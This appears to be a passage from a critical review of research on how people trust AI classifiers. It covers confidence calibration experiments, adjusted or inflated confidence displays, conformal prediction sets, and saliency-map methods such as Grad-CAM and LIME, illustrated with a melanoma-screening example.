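A single answer can't be calibrated or miscalibrated, because calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy over many answers. Suppose a classifier gives 100 answers with high confidence (80%) and 100 with low confidence (40%). If 80 of the first hundred and 40 of the second are right, the classifier is perfectly calibrated. But 20 of its high-confidence answers are wrong and 40 of its low-confidence answers are right. By the puzzle experiment's standard, those 60 answers, 30% of the total, are miscalibrated.

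The experiment is therefore mainly about discrimination. It compares cases in which the confidence label points towards the right decision with cases in which it points away from it. Anyone who follows confident advice and ignores unconfident advice will do well in the first set of cases and badly in the second, whatever the system's overall calibration. The 18-point difference is good evidence that people act on confidence labels, but it doesn't show how much accuracy users would gain if a classifier displayed a well-calibrated 80% instead of 92%.

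The confidence labels strongly affected two measures of bias, for which values above 1 mean that the error was more common than the correct response. Automation bias, accepting wrong advice after a right first answer, was 0.14 when the wrong advice had low confidence and 0.46 when it had high confidence. Conservatism bias, rejecting right advice after a wrong first answer, was 0.54 when the right advice had high confidence (the calibrated set). It was 6.29 when the right advice had low confidence, which means that most people whose first answer was wrong ignored the advice. This probably reduced accuracy considerably, because people in the pilot study had solved only about a quarter of the puzzles and so had many wrong answers to correct.

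People would have done better to ignore the labels almost entirely. Of the 15 high or low confidence labels, eight were accurate and seven were misleading, so they were roughly no more useful than chance. Fregosi and colleagues nonetheless suggest that participants sensed when the labels were misleading, because participants rated the advice as slightly more useful in the calibrated cases (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). Ratings varied more with the level of confidence, averaging 2.48 for high-confidence advice and 1.87 for low-confidence advice.

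That small difference in usefulness does not necessarily mean that anyone noticed a mismatch. People may recognise a right answer when they see it, and Fregosi and colleagues do not state how many answers in each set were right. Without that number, the accuracy results are also harder to interpret, because advice can correct a mistake only if it is right, and can cause one if it is wrong. Each puzzle had the same label for everyone, so some of the difference between the sets could also come from the puzzles themselves, as Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge.

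### Confident errors and unconfident successes

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) tracked people's trust from one answer to the next, which neither of the previous experiments did. It used a betting game with a simulated question-answering system. Participants saw 60 questions, each with the system's answer and a confidence score. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then learned the result. The questions were about invented events, such as the discovery of a fictional painting, so nobody could know or look up the answers.

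Dhuliawala and colleagues measure trust by the size of the bet, but strictly speaking, this measures trust in the confidence score. A participant who sees an answer with 22% confidence can bet the full 10 cents that it is *wrong*, and will if they think low scores reliably indicate mistakes.

For the control group, all 60 questions had what Dhuliawala and colleagues call calibrated confidence. The system was right 70% of the time, with scores drawn evenly from 45% to 85% for right answers and from 20% to 55% for wrong ones. By the usual definition, these scores are badly calibrated. Every answer scored above 55% is right and every answer scored below 45% is wrong, average confidence is 57% against an accuracy of 70%, and the expected calibration error is 0.27. But the scores are excellent at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. A participant who knew how the scores worked could judge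 about 91% of answers correctly, and the control group judged 89% correctly. People can evidently learn to use badly calibrated scores very well if they get immediate feedback and the scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

Two other groups started in the same way, but the scores on questions 11 to 15 were misleading. One group saw five wrong answers with scores between 70% and 100% (confident errors), and the other saw five right answers with scores between 10% and 40% (unconfident successes). The remaining 45 questions were like those of the control group.

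After the confident errors, people bet about 5 cents on average and 78% of their judgements were right, compared with 7 cents and 89% in the control group. In an analysis of how each person's bets changed, the drop was 1.4 cents. Unconfident successes also reduced bets, but by less. Earnings differed little between these two groups, though. After question 15, people who had seen confident errors earned 4.0 cents per question and those who had seen unconfident successes earned 4.2, compared with 5.2 in the control group.

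Dhuliawala and colleagues conclude that confident errors damage trust more than unconfident correct answers do. The experiment supports this, but it can't show that confidence was the reason, because one group saw five errors in a row while the other saw five correct answers. If the first ten answers were typical, the system's observed accuracy after 15 questions was about 47% in the first group and 80% in the second. Rechkemmer and Yin's speed-dating experiment found that observed accuracy strongly affects trust. A group that saw five errors with *low* confidence would have helped to separate the two explanations.

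A further experiment varied the number of confident errors.

| Confident errors | Earnings per question afterwards | Average bet, last 20 questions | Correct judgements, last 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% |
| 1 | 4.8¢ | 6.4¢ | 88% |
| 3 | 5.0¢ | 5.9¢ | 82% |
| 5 | 4.0¢ | 5.3¢ | 90% |
| 7 | 3.7¢ | 5.5¢ | 86% |
| 9 | 2.9¢ | 5.8¢ | 84% |

A single confident error had no detectable effect on bets, but three did. In the group that saw five, people's judgement of the scores had nearly recovered by the last 20 questions, when they were right 90% of the time, but they still bet 1.5 cents less than the control group. At that accuracy, each extra cent staked earns 0.8 cents on average, so the smaller bets cost them about 1.2 cents per question.

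The whole experiment took less than seven minutes on average, so "slow recovery" here describes only the 45 questions after the errors, which lasted about five minutes. Dhuliawala and colleagues note that longer gaps between uses might weaken the effect. We can't tell from this experiment whether a doctor who uses a classifier twice a week would forget a bad run or remember one frightening mistake for years.

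Distrust also spread to other kinds of question. When the confident errors were all in mathematics or all in trivia, people's bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected kind and by 0.53 cents on the other. That could be reasonable if the same fault causes errors in both. But a classifier may be overconfident about only one type of lesion, and a doctor misled by those predictions would then discount too many good predictions about the others.

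The harm from overconfidence and underconfidence also depends on the task. The betting game rewarded and punished both kinds of judgement equally. In skin-cancer screening, a confident false alarm may lead to an unnecessary operation, while a correct "melanoma" label with a score of 30% may lead a doctor to send the patient home. The expected calibration error doesn't reflect this difference because it ignores whether confidence is above or below accuracy.

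### Classifiers that are always confident

The experiments above used scripted or simulated scores. A group of researchers, several of them at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, instead compared two kinds of image classifier. The standard kind, which they call uncalibrated, is trained on labelled images of its categories and tends to report high confidence on any image, including those that belong to none of its categories. The other kind, which they call calibrated, is also trained on unrelated images, with a modified training penalty that makes it report low confidence on them.

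Meyers, Murry and colleagues, in *Exploring User Evaluations of Machine Learning Models*, asked 130 people to check labels on photographs of cats and dogs. Each participant worked with one kind of classifier for ten rounds. In each round, they had 15 seconds to check 15 photographs, about three of which had the wrong label. A green border meant confidence of at least 80%, and a yellow border meant lower confidence. Participants lost 25 cents of a $10 bonus for every photograph that ended up with the wrong label.

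Afterwards, participants described the classifier in their own words, and raters who didn't know which classifier each person had used sorted the comments into themes. Among people with the calibrated model, comments that the classifier was accurate when it was confident were 430% more common, and comments that it was unreliable were 54% less common. One person in this group estimated that predictions with green borders were right about 95% of the time and that those with yellow borders were wrong about as often.

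Not all the comments favoured the calibrated model. People who used it were more likely to be neutral about its accuracy and reliability. They were also more likely to say that it was not ready for use, though less likely to say that it needed more training. These percentages are based on counts of comments, some of them probably small. Meyers and colleagues highlighted differences of more than 30% but did not test whether they could be due to chance, so the individual figures deserve little weight. The comments about confidence are more persuasive because they describe something participants could use.

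The behavioural results are clearer. Meyers and colleagues report that in the larger 2024 study these comments came from, people did the task better with the calibrated model. In another 2024 study by the same group, people who used both kinds of classifier decided faster with the calibrated one, thought it performed better and were more willing to rely on it. Being able to compare the two may have mattered. The group's explanation is that people struggle to judge a classifier's trustworthiness without another one as a reference.

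As in the puzzle experiment, discrimination is useful here, meaning how well the scores separate correct classifications from mistakes. If nearly every border is green, the colour doesn't help users decide which of the 15 photographs to check first. Borders that turn yellow for most mistakes save time, even if classifications scored at 80% are actually correct 70% or 90% of the time. The two-colour display would hide most calibration errors anyway, because scores of 81% and 99% look the same.

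Later work by the group varied accuracy as well as confidence. Harris and colleagues summarise experiments from 2024 in which novices rated confident but inaccurate classifiers least trustworthy. They also performed worst and took longest to decide with these classifiers. These results seem to conflict with the city experiment, in which people couldn't identify an overconfident AI and trusted it as much as a well-calibrated one.

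The most likely explanation is that users of the image classifiers could check the answers themselves. Almost anyone can see that a photograph labelled "dog" shows a cat, so they notice immediately that the classifier is overconfident when it puts a green border around the photograph. In the city experiment, by contrast, participants were wrong about a third of the time on their own, got no feedback in the first experiment, and saw confidence scores that were off by only ten points. A doctor examining an ambiguous mole is closer to that position. Miscalibration is then hardest to notice when a confidence score would be most useful, so the classifier's supplier has to check its scores against known diagnoses before the doctor relies on them.

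## Other ways to report a classifier's uncertainty

Even if the supplier has calibrated the mole classifier's scores, the doctor may underrate a 92% chance or not know how to combine it with their own judgment of the mole. Some researchers have therefore adjusted the number to account for how people react to it, and others have replaced it with a list of possible answers.

### Correcting for how people weigh probabilities

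People often act as if high probabilities were lower than they are and low ones higher. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe choices under risk, has a formula for this. A stated probability p carries the weight

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

A γ of 1 means no distortion, and smaller values mean more distortion. Nizri and colleagues used 0.71, an earlier estimate for people in the United States. For a stated probability of 90%, 0.9^0.71 is 0.928 and 0.1^0.71 is 0.195. The stated 90% therefore feels like 0.928 / (0.928 + 0.195)^(1/0.71), or about 79%.

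| Stated probability | 1% | 10% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt as | 4% | 17% | 46% | 60% | 79% | 95% |

The correction applies the formula in reverse. For the user to perceive 90% confidence, the screen has to show 97%. Nizri and colleagues used an approximate reverse formula that is off by less than one percentage point on average but overshoots near the top of the scale. It turns a calibrated 90% into 99.8% and the doctor's 92% into slightly more than 100%, which a screen can only show as 100%.

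Two experiments tested the correction. In one, 150 online workers saw the chance of rain on each of 20 days and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people playing loan officers rated 20 applications, saw a trained model's estimate of the chance that the borrower would repay, and could revise their rating. Four groups saw the model's raw or calibrated scores, with or without the correction, and a fifth saw corrected scores followed by random outcomes. After each case, everyone learned whether it had rained or the borrower had repaid.

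Nizri and colleagues calculated the correlation between the model's predictions and each participant's ratings. Calibration alone hardly changed the correlation, which rose slightly for rain and fell slightly for loans. Adding the correction to the calibrated scores raised it significantly in both experiments, although trust ratings stayed the same. In a shorter version published in 2026, they conclude that the correction helps both people who rely only on the model and people who have other information. For loans, though, corrected scores from the calibrated model did not do significantly better than corrected scores from the uncalibrated one.

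A higher correlation doesn't mean better decisions, and it may not mean that the correction fixed anyone's perception. The approximate formula turns 10% into 4.5% and 90% into 99.8%, so it spreads the scores out. If people's ratings vary randomly as much as before, more widely spread scores will correlate with them more strongly, even if prospect theory is wrong about how people perceive probabilities. The group with random outcomes can't rule this out, because its members could learn from them that the scores were worthless.

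The correction also uses the same value of γ for every user, so someone who already reads probabilities accurately would see 99.8% for an answer that is right 90% of the time. Nizri and colleagues acknowledge that their value came from a general survey and want to adapt it to the task and the user.

### Overstated confidence

A designer could also look for the distortion that makes users most accurate, without relying on a theory of perception. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) tried this on four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities, detecting sarcasm and estimating incomes. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants, which tended to be less confident on harder questions, as a trained classifier would be. Participants placed a pointer on a scale between two answers, saw the advice as a mark on the same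 scale, and could then move the pointer.

People moved it only about half the time. Vodrahalli and colleagues used these records to train two small neural networks, one to predict whether a person would react to the advice and one to predict how far they would move. They then searched for the change in displayed confidence that gave these simulated users the best final answers. If p is the original confidence in the recommended answer, the displayed confidence is

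$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha L+\beta)}}, \qquad L=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

For example, with α and β both set to 1, a confidence score of 55% becomes 77% and 92% becomes 97%. The recommended answer never changes, but no answer is shown with less than 73% confidence. The best β in the simulations was large, so the modified advice there had no low scores either.

Vodrahalli and colleagues then recruited 50 new people per task and randomly showed them the original or the modified confidence. The modified version improved final accuracy more than the original on nearly all the tasks. In a repeat with British participants, the advantage was 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities.

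The AI was more accurate than unaided people on every task, by 26 points for paintings, 17 for cities, and 5 to 8 for sarcasm and incomes. As in Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment, following such an AI more tends to make people more accurate. The benefit was larger for paintings and cities, where the AI had the largest advantage over people. In the later city experiment with scripted advice, the AI was only about five points better than people, and overstating its confidence made its advice less useful. Overstatement therefore seems to help when users should defer to the AI much more than they do, and a designer can't assume this is true of doctors.

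Inflating the reported confidence also misleads people, most of all when the classifier is unsure. If a classifier labels a harmless mole "melanoma" with 55% confidence, the doctor has good reason to look again. If the reported confidence is raised to 77%, the doctor has much less reason to do so, but the label is still wrong. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their AI can mislead users. They write that they aimed to show why designers should study how people use advice, not to propose a method for practical use.

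Elsewhere in the paper they are less cautious. They describe the change as a possible "nudge" that helps people take account of a number they would otherwise underrate, and argue that designers with an accurate enough model of human behaviour could use the method. But the simulated users never learn, whereas a doctor who receives laboratory results could eventually notice that answers scored at 77% are right only about half the time, and might then discount all the scores. Participants in the experiment had little chance to notice such a mismatch because they got no feedback on individual questions.

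### Understated confidence as a lesson

The opposite distortion, scores that are too cautious, may help people judge better when they work alone. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes an experiment in which 300 novices estimated the chance that a white blood cell was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They judged 100 cells with feedback, then another 100 with a classifier's output after each one, and finally 180 alone. The classifier was about 94% accurate, but its original scores were too cautious. One group saw those scores, another saw recalibrated ones, and a third saw only the labels.

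The novices were far too confident at first. Nearly half their estimates were at most 10% or at least 90%, although they were right only about 70% of the time. Only the group that saw the cautious scores became better calibrated. The average squared gap between their estimates and the actual frequencies fell from about 0.063 to 0.041, or from a typical gap of roughly 25 percentage points to 20. The recalibrated scores produced no improvement. More than 80% of them were at most 10% or at least 90%, as they should be for such an accurate classifier, so overconfident novices saw few examples of more cautious estimates.

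People learned to make less extreme estimates in general, but they did not become better than the other groups at telling which cells they should doubt more. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that people's confidence moves towards the confidence an AI displays.

The researchers reject secret misreporting. They want users to still have access to the calibrated score, and any score altered for teaching to be clearly labeled. Participants took the final test in the same session and without the classifier, so the experiment didn't measure how long the improvement lasts or whether participants would rely on a classifier more appropriately.

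### Scores matched to the user's own confidence

The distortions described so far arise when people misread or misuse a correct probability. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that a calibrated score can be inadequate even for a user who makes no such mistake. This is because a score that is right on average may be badly wrong among the cases where the user has a particular opinion.

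Their rational user follows one rule. A doctor who would remove a mole at a given level of their own suspicion and a given score would also remove it if either were higher. Following this rule can prevent the doctor from making the best decisions, even though it sounds undeniable. Suppose the classifier gives 100 moles a 40% chance of melanoma and another 100 a 60% chance, and the doctor suspects melanoma in half of each group. These invented figures are the share that turn out to be melanomas.

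| | Classifier gives 40% | Classifier gives 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor doubts melanoma | 5 of 50 (10%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| Doctor suspects melanoma | 35 of 50 (70%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |

The classifier is perfectly calibrated, with 40 melanomas among the 100 moles it gives 40% and 60 among the 100 it gives 60%. The doctor's suspicion is also informative, since 55% of the suspected moles are melanomas, compared with 45% of the others. If a missed melanoma and an unnecessary removal were equally bad, the best policy would be to remove a mole when the doctor suspects it or the classifier gives it 60%, but not both. That policy gets 150 of the 200 decisions right. A rational doctor would never follow it, because it means leaving a mole alone when the evidence for melanoma seems strongest. The best policy they would follow is to remove every mole except those in the top-left cell, which the doctor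 doesn't suspect and the classifier gives 40%. That gets 140 decisions right.

This pattern could arise if the doctor and the classifier share a weakness. Both might react to ragged edges that are often harmless, so their agreement would be weaker evidence of melanoma than it seems. In the bottom-left cell, the doctor might suspect melanoma because of something the photograph doesn't show, such as a family history. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that the problem can occur even if the score is the true chance of melanoma given everything in the photograph, because the doctor may know something else.

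Their remedy is a condition they call human alignment. Among cases where the user's confidence and the classifier's score are both the same or higher, the outcome must be at least as frequent. With Y = 1 for melanoma, B for the classifier's score and H for the doctor's confidence that it is melanoma,

$$P(Y=1\mid B=b,\,H=h)\;\le\; P(Y=1\mid B=b',\,H=h') \quad\text{whenever } b\le b' \text{ and } h\le h'.$$

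When this holds, a rational user could follow at least one of the best policies. If it fails slightly, the loss is small. A designer can meet the condition by calibrating the scores separately for each level of the user's confidence, which is a form of multicalibration. In the example, the screen would show 10% or 80% to a doctor who doubts melanoma and 70% or 40% to one who suspects it. Removing every mole with a displayed score above 50% would then get all 150 right.

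This method requires the software to know the doctor's opinion before it displays a score. It also needs enough past cases at each level of confidence to calculate the new scores. Two doctors could also see different scores for the same photograph, which might be hard to explain to them or to the patient.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for evidence in existing data from 471 people on the same four tasks that Vodrahalli and colleagues used. For city photographs, the scores came close to meeting the alignment condition, and only on this task did people with advice separate the two possible answers better than the AI alone. For paintings, sarcasm and incomes, the scores violated the condition more often, and people with advice did worse than the AI alone. Because the four tasks differ in many other ways, comparing them can't show that alignment caused the difference. The researchers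 advise treating the conclusion with caution until someone varies alignment within a single task.

In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) had 703 people play a card game with a simulated AI. In each of 24 rounds, players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile would be red or black. They then saw the AI's estimate of the chance of red and could change their guess. For three groups of players, the AI was perfectly calibrated by design, and the researchers varied its alignment by choosing which cards players saw.

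The researchers counted a guess as right if it named the more common colour in the pile. When the first guess was wrong, players in the two better-aligned groups made a right final guess at least 15 percentage points more often than players in the worst-aligned group. A fourth group had the same cards as the worst-aligned group, but saw scores that the researchers had recalibrated for each level of players' confidence. Recalibration raised the rate of right final guesses by only about 2 percentage points. The evidence for this increase was strong for players whose first guess was right and weak for those whose first guess was wrong.

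The 15-point difference is weaker support for the theory than it looks. By the researchers' own calculation, a rational player's best possible result was almost the same in every group, so the limit described in the theorem can't explain the difference. A simpler explanation is that they created poor alignment by making the visible cards resemble the AI's estimate instead of the real pile, so when players guessed wrongly, the AI was often wrong in the same direction. Like the model in Lu and Yin's experiment that always agreed with the majority, the AI could not correct mistakes that it shared. The fourth group is a fairer test of what a designer could achieve by changing the scores, and the gain in that group was small.

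### Prediction sets

A classifier can also show every category it can't reasonably rule out, instead of a percentage. A doctor might see "melanoma or ordinary mole" for one photograph and "melanoma" alone for another. A method called conformal prediction builds these sets so that the share that miss the true category stays within a limit chosen in advance.

To see how it works, suppose the supplier has 19 photographs with confirmed diagnoses that the classifier did not train on, and accepts an error rate of 10%. For each one, the supplier takes the probability that the classifier gave to the *true* category and subtracts it from one. The result is large when the classifier did badly. With n photographs and error rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest of these results, where

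$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil = \lceil 20 \times 0.9 \rceil = 18.$$

(The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.) If the three largest results are 0.89, 0.95 and 0.98, the 18th smallest is 0.95. The set for a new photograph contains every category whose result would be below 0.95, meaning those with a probability above 5%.

For the doctor's original photograph, the classifier gave melanoma 92.1%, ordinary mole 6.2% and harmless keratosis 1.7%, so the set contains melanoma and ordinary mole. Larger sets indicate more uncertainty. A blurred photograph with probabilities of 48%, 40% and 12% would get all three categories, and a clear one with 97%, 2% and 1% would get only melanoma.

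If the new photograph is the same kind as the other 19, the result for its true category is equally likely to land in any of 20 positions among theirs. In 18 of those positions it falls below the threshold, so the set contains the true category 90% of the time. This guarantee holds even if the classifier's probabilities are inflated, because the inflation affects the 19 photographs too. To guarantee an error rate of 1%, the supplier would need at least 99 photographs, because with fewer the set would have to include every category.

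The 90% is an average over all patients, so if melanomas are rare, the sets could contain the true category for nearly every ordinary mole but miss a third of the melanomas. The guarantee fails if the doctor's photographs differ from the supplier's, for instance because the clinic has a worse camera.

A set also discards information. The doctor sees two categories, but not that the classifier assigns one about 15 times the probability of the other. With a calibrated probability, a doctor can in principle weigh the risk of a missed melanoma against the harm of a scar. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that no equivalent rule exists for a prediction set, so the best way for a person to use one is undefined.

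People may still benefit from sets. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) used trained models to help people identify household objects in photographs, emotions in online comments, and names in sentences. Participants worked without help, with the model's three most probable categories, or with a conformal set. The researchers matched the two kinds of list to contain the right answer about equally often. On all three tasks, participants were significantly more accurate with conformal sets than with lists of three, though sets did not always make them faster than participants without help.

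Cresswell and colleagues attribute this to the size of the set, which indicates how uncertain the model is, but the sets may instead have helped by revealing the model's first choice. Neither list showed the model's ranking or scores, so someone who saw three categories could not tell which one ranked first. The conformal sets for object photographs contained 1.7 categories on average, so many must have held only the first choice. The model's first choice was right on 83% of the photographs. The experiment therefore shows that a short list of varying length is better than an unranked list of three, but a single answer with a confidence score might have done as well.

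In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) asked 600 people to label 16 photographs each, choosing from a thousand categories. Participants had either no help or one of three aids: a trained network's first choice with its confidence score, its ten most probable categories with their scores, or a conformal prediction set with an intended error rate of 5%. Twelve of the 16 photographs had severe artificial damage such as blur, snow or frost.

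On undamaged photographs, people shown prediction sets were no more accurate than people shown either of the other displays, and were sometimes less accurate. Sets had some advantage on damaged photographs, especially when the sets were small. The contents of the lists may explain these results. On the easy undamaged photographs, the network's first choice was always right, yet half of these photographs came with sets of about 20 categories, and the extra categories could only distract. On the hard damaged photographs, the first choice was almost never right and the list of ten often missed the answer, while the set contained it nine times in ten. Those sets were long, averaging 30 categories for half of the photographs and 91 for the other half.

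The sets thus helped with damaged photographs, which the guarantee doesn't cover because they are unlike the photographs used to set the threshold. The sets still contained the right answer so often partly because of the photographs the researchers happened to choose. In other selections, they contained it closer to 80% of the time.

A stricter design would stop users from choosing a category outside the set. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues describe a 16-category experiment by Straitouri and Rodriguez, which suggested that people made more accurate decisions under this restriction when the model was well calibrated. But users cannot be right when the set omits the true category. If that happens in 10% of cases, they can be right at most 90% of the time. For example, a doctor who recognised a melanoma could not enter that diagnosis if the set had left it out.

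It is less clear whether prediction sets change trust. In an earlier study by Babbar and colleagues, people with sets reported more trust than people who saw only the first choice, but each group had just 15 people. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues instead asked participants how much of their possible earnings they would pay to have the same display again. Participants offered roughly the same amount for all three displays, and if anything undervalued the sets relative to the other two.

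## Saliency maps and example-based explanations of image classifiers

Confidence scores and prediction sets show the doctor how sure the classifier is. A saliency map is meant to show what in the photograph led the classifier to answer "melanoma", by colouring the pixels that most affected the answer. A red patch on the mole's ragged edge may reassure the doctor, while one on a stray hair or a pen mark may worry them. Whether either reaction is justified depends on how the software makes the map.

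### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced one of the best-known saliency methods. It works on convolutional networks, whose later layers turn an image into coarse grids called feature maps. Each map records how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM normally uses the last convolutional layer, where the patterns can be as complex as parts of objects and the grid still preserves their position.

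To explain "melanoma", the software takes the network's raw score for melanoma, yᶜ, before softmax. For each cell of feature map Aᵏ, it calculates how fast the score would rise if the value in that cell rose slightly. The average over all Z cells is the weight of that feature map:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

The software then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell, and replaces negative totals with zero:

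$$L^c = \max\left(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

Finally, it stretches this grid over the photograph and colours it. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid had only 14 × 14 cells, which is why the patches look blurry.

Suppose a tiny network has two feature maps of four cells each. One responds to ragged borders and has a weight of 0.5 for melanoma, and the other responds to even colour and has a weight of −0.4. (Real feature maps don't come with names, so this is already tidier than practice.)

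| Part of the photograph | Ragged border | Even colour | Weighted total | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Lower left | 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Upper right | 0 | 2 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Lower right | 0 | 3 | −1.2 | 0 |

The right side of the mole counted *against* melanoma, but the last step removed that evidence from the map, so the doctor sees red on the left and nothing on the right. The doctor also can't tell whether the left side mattered for its shape or its colour, because the map shows only location. Software usually scales the colours so that the strongest cell is bright red, which can make weak evidence look much like strong evidence.

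Above all, a saliency map doesn't show whether the classifier's answer is right. When Selvaraju and colleagues examined mistakes by VGG-16, a convolutional network, they found that seemingly unreasonable answers had reasonable-looking explanations. They count this as a merit because it helps researchers understand the errors, but it can also make the errors harder for users to spot.

In another demonstration, they altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that VGG-16 was more than 99.99% confident that it showed an airliner. The network gave "boxer" and "tiger cat" probabilities of practically zero, but the Grad-CAM maps for those classes still located both animals correctly. A map can therefore highlight the right object even when the network assigns that object a very low probability.

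### Finding a faulty classifier

Researchers first argued for saliency maps as a way to expose classifiers that get answers right for bad reasons. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately built such a classifier. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's appearance.

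Researchers showed 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course ten photographs labeled by a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies. The classifier labeled eight correctly but got a husky in snow and a wolf without snow wrong. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it worked. They then saw the same photographs with explanations made by a method called LIME, which hides patches of an image in many combinations, records how the output changes, and keeps the patches that affect it most.

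| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The second row is more convincing because it records something the students learned. The fall in trust is harder to interpret. All the students judged a bad classifier, so the study can't show whether the same explanations would have left trust in a good classifier intact. The study also had no group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, and some students in such a group might have worked out the role of the snow on their second look.

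Even taken at face value, the result concerns trust in the classifier as a whole, not in individual answers. Most of its answers in this set were right. It would correctly label a wolf in snow "wolf", and the explanation would highlight the snow. A student who saw that explanation would have good reason not to use the classifier in summer, but little reason to reject that answer.

Researchers can use maps in the same way to repair a model. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to distinguish doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search, in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network labelled several female doctors as nurses. After the researchers added more pictures of female doctors and male nurses to the training set, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

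They also tested whether ordinary users could pick the better of two networks. VGG-16 scored 79 on a standard measure of accuracy and AlexNet scored 69. The 54 online workers saw only images that both networks had labelled correctly, so they couldn't tell the networks apart by their answers. For each image, workers compared a map from each network and rated which network seemed more reliable, from −2 (clearly AlexNet) to +2 (clearly VGG-16). The average rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with a sharper, pixel-level map called Guided Backpropagation, and 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation alone.

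That looks like appropriate trust, at least between systems. Two years later, another experiment cast doubt on what the workers had been judging.

### Maps that barely depend on the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a saliency map can't explain what a network has learned if the map looks the same after that learning is erased. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer starting from the output, and compared the maps before and after.

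Maps from Grad-CAM and from plain gradients (how much each pixel affects the score) changed substantially when the network's layers were randomized. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed, even when the whole network was random. Two other methods fell in between. Their maps of a bird still showed its outline after several layers were randomized, but the pattern of positive and negative evidence was unrelated to the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

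In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise the shuffled labels, so the networks did no better than guessing on new images. For a handwritten zero, Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence. Adebayo and colleagues compare the methods that failed with an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines without using a classifier. To a person, an outline of a bird looks like a sensible reason for answering "bird".

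The 54 workers identified the better network from two kinds of map that later failed these checks, meaning that the maps barely depend on what a network has learned. The maps may still depend on the network's design. VGG-16 and AlexNet have different layers, and that alone may have made VGG-16's maps look cleaner. If so, the workers would have preferred VGG-16 even with random weights. Nobody tested this, but the original result is much weaker evidence of appropriate trust than it seemed in 2016.

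*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of these checks depend on the task. If a picture contains one obvious object, a good map of a trained network and a map of a random one may both highlight it. The researchers therefore built pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test because its maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from those of a random network. So failing the original test doesn't prove that a method is useless for every task.

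Passing the randomisation test doesn't prove that a map is correct either. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a set of patches. It found that the maps changed a great deal, and concluded that the highlighted regions are what the model uses. The result doesn't justify that conclusion, because a method that produced unrelated noise for each network would also pass.

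### Ratings of trust

People looking at a map can see only whether it is tidy and whether it covers the object they would have used themselves to classify the image. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes the resulting confirmation bias, in which a map that highlights the expected object seems correct even if the network relied on something else.

A recent study shows that trust ratings can differ greatly from reliability. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) tried to make gradient maps less noisy by changing how they trained the network. One version had ordinary training, another had adversarial training, which uses images altered to provoke mistakes, and a third added a step that smooths the network's feature maps. Sixty-five graduate students with computer vision experience looked at maps from all three without knowing which was which, and rated their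 agreement with the statement "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification."

| Training | Trust (1 to 5) | Accuracy on clothing images | Accuracy on small colour photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.02 | 89.9% | 90.9% |
| Adversarial | 3.08 | 79.9% | 80.5% |
| Adversarial with smoothing | 3.14 | 80.3% | 80.8% |

The students trusted the most accurate network least. The two networks they preferred made about twice as many mistakes on ordinary images. Bhusal and colleagues present the higher ratings as a success, and they are one as a measure of how much people like the maps. Students complained that the ordinary maps were "too noisy" and praised the smoothed ones for matching the object better. But the students had no information about accuracy, and higher ratings for less accurate networks can't be evidence of appropriate trust.

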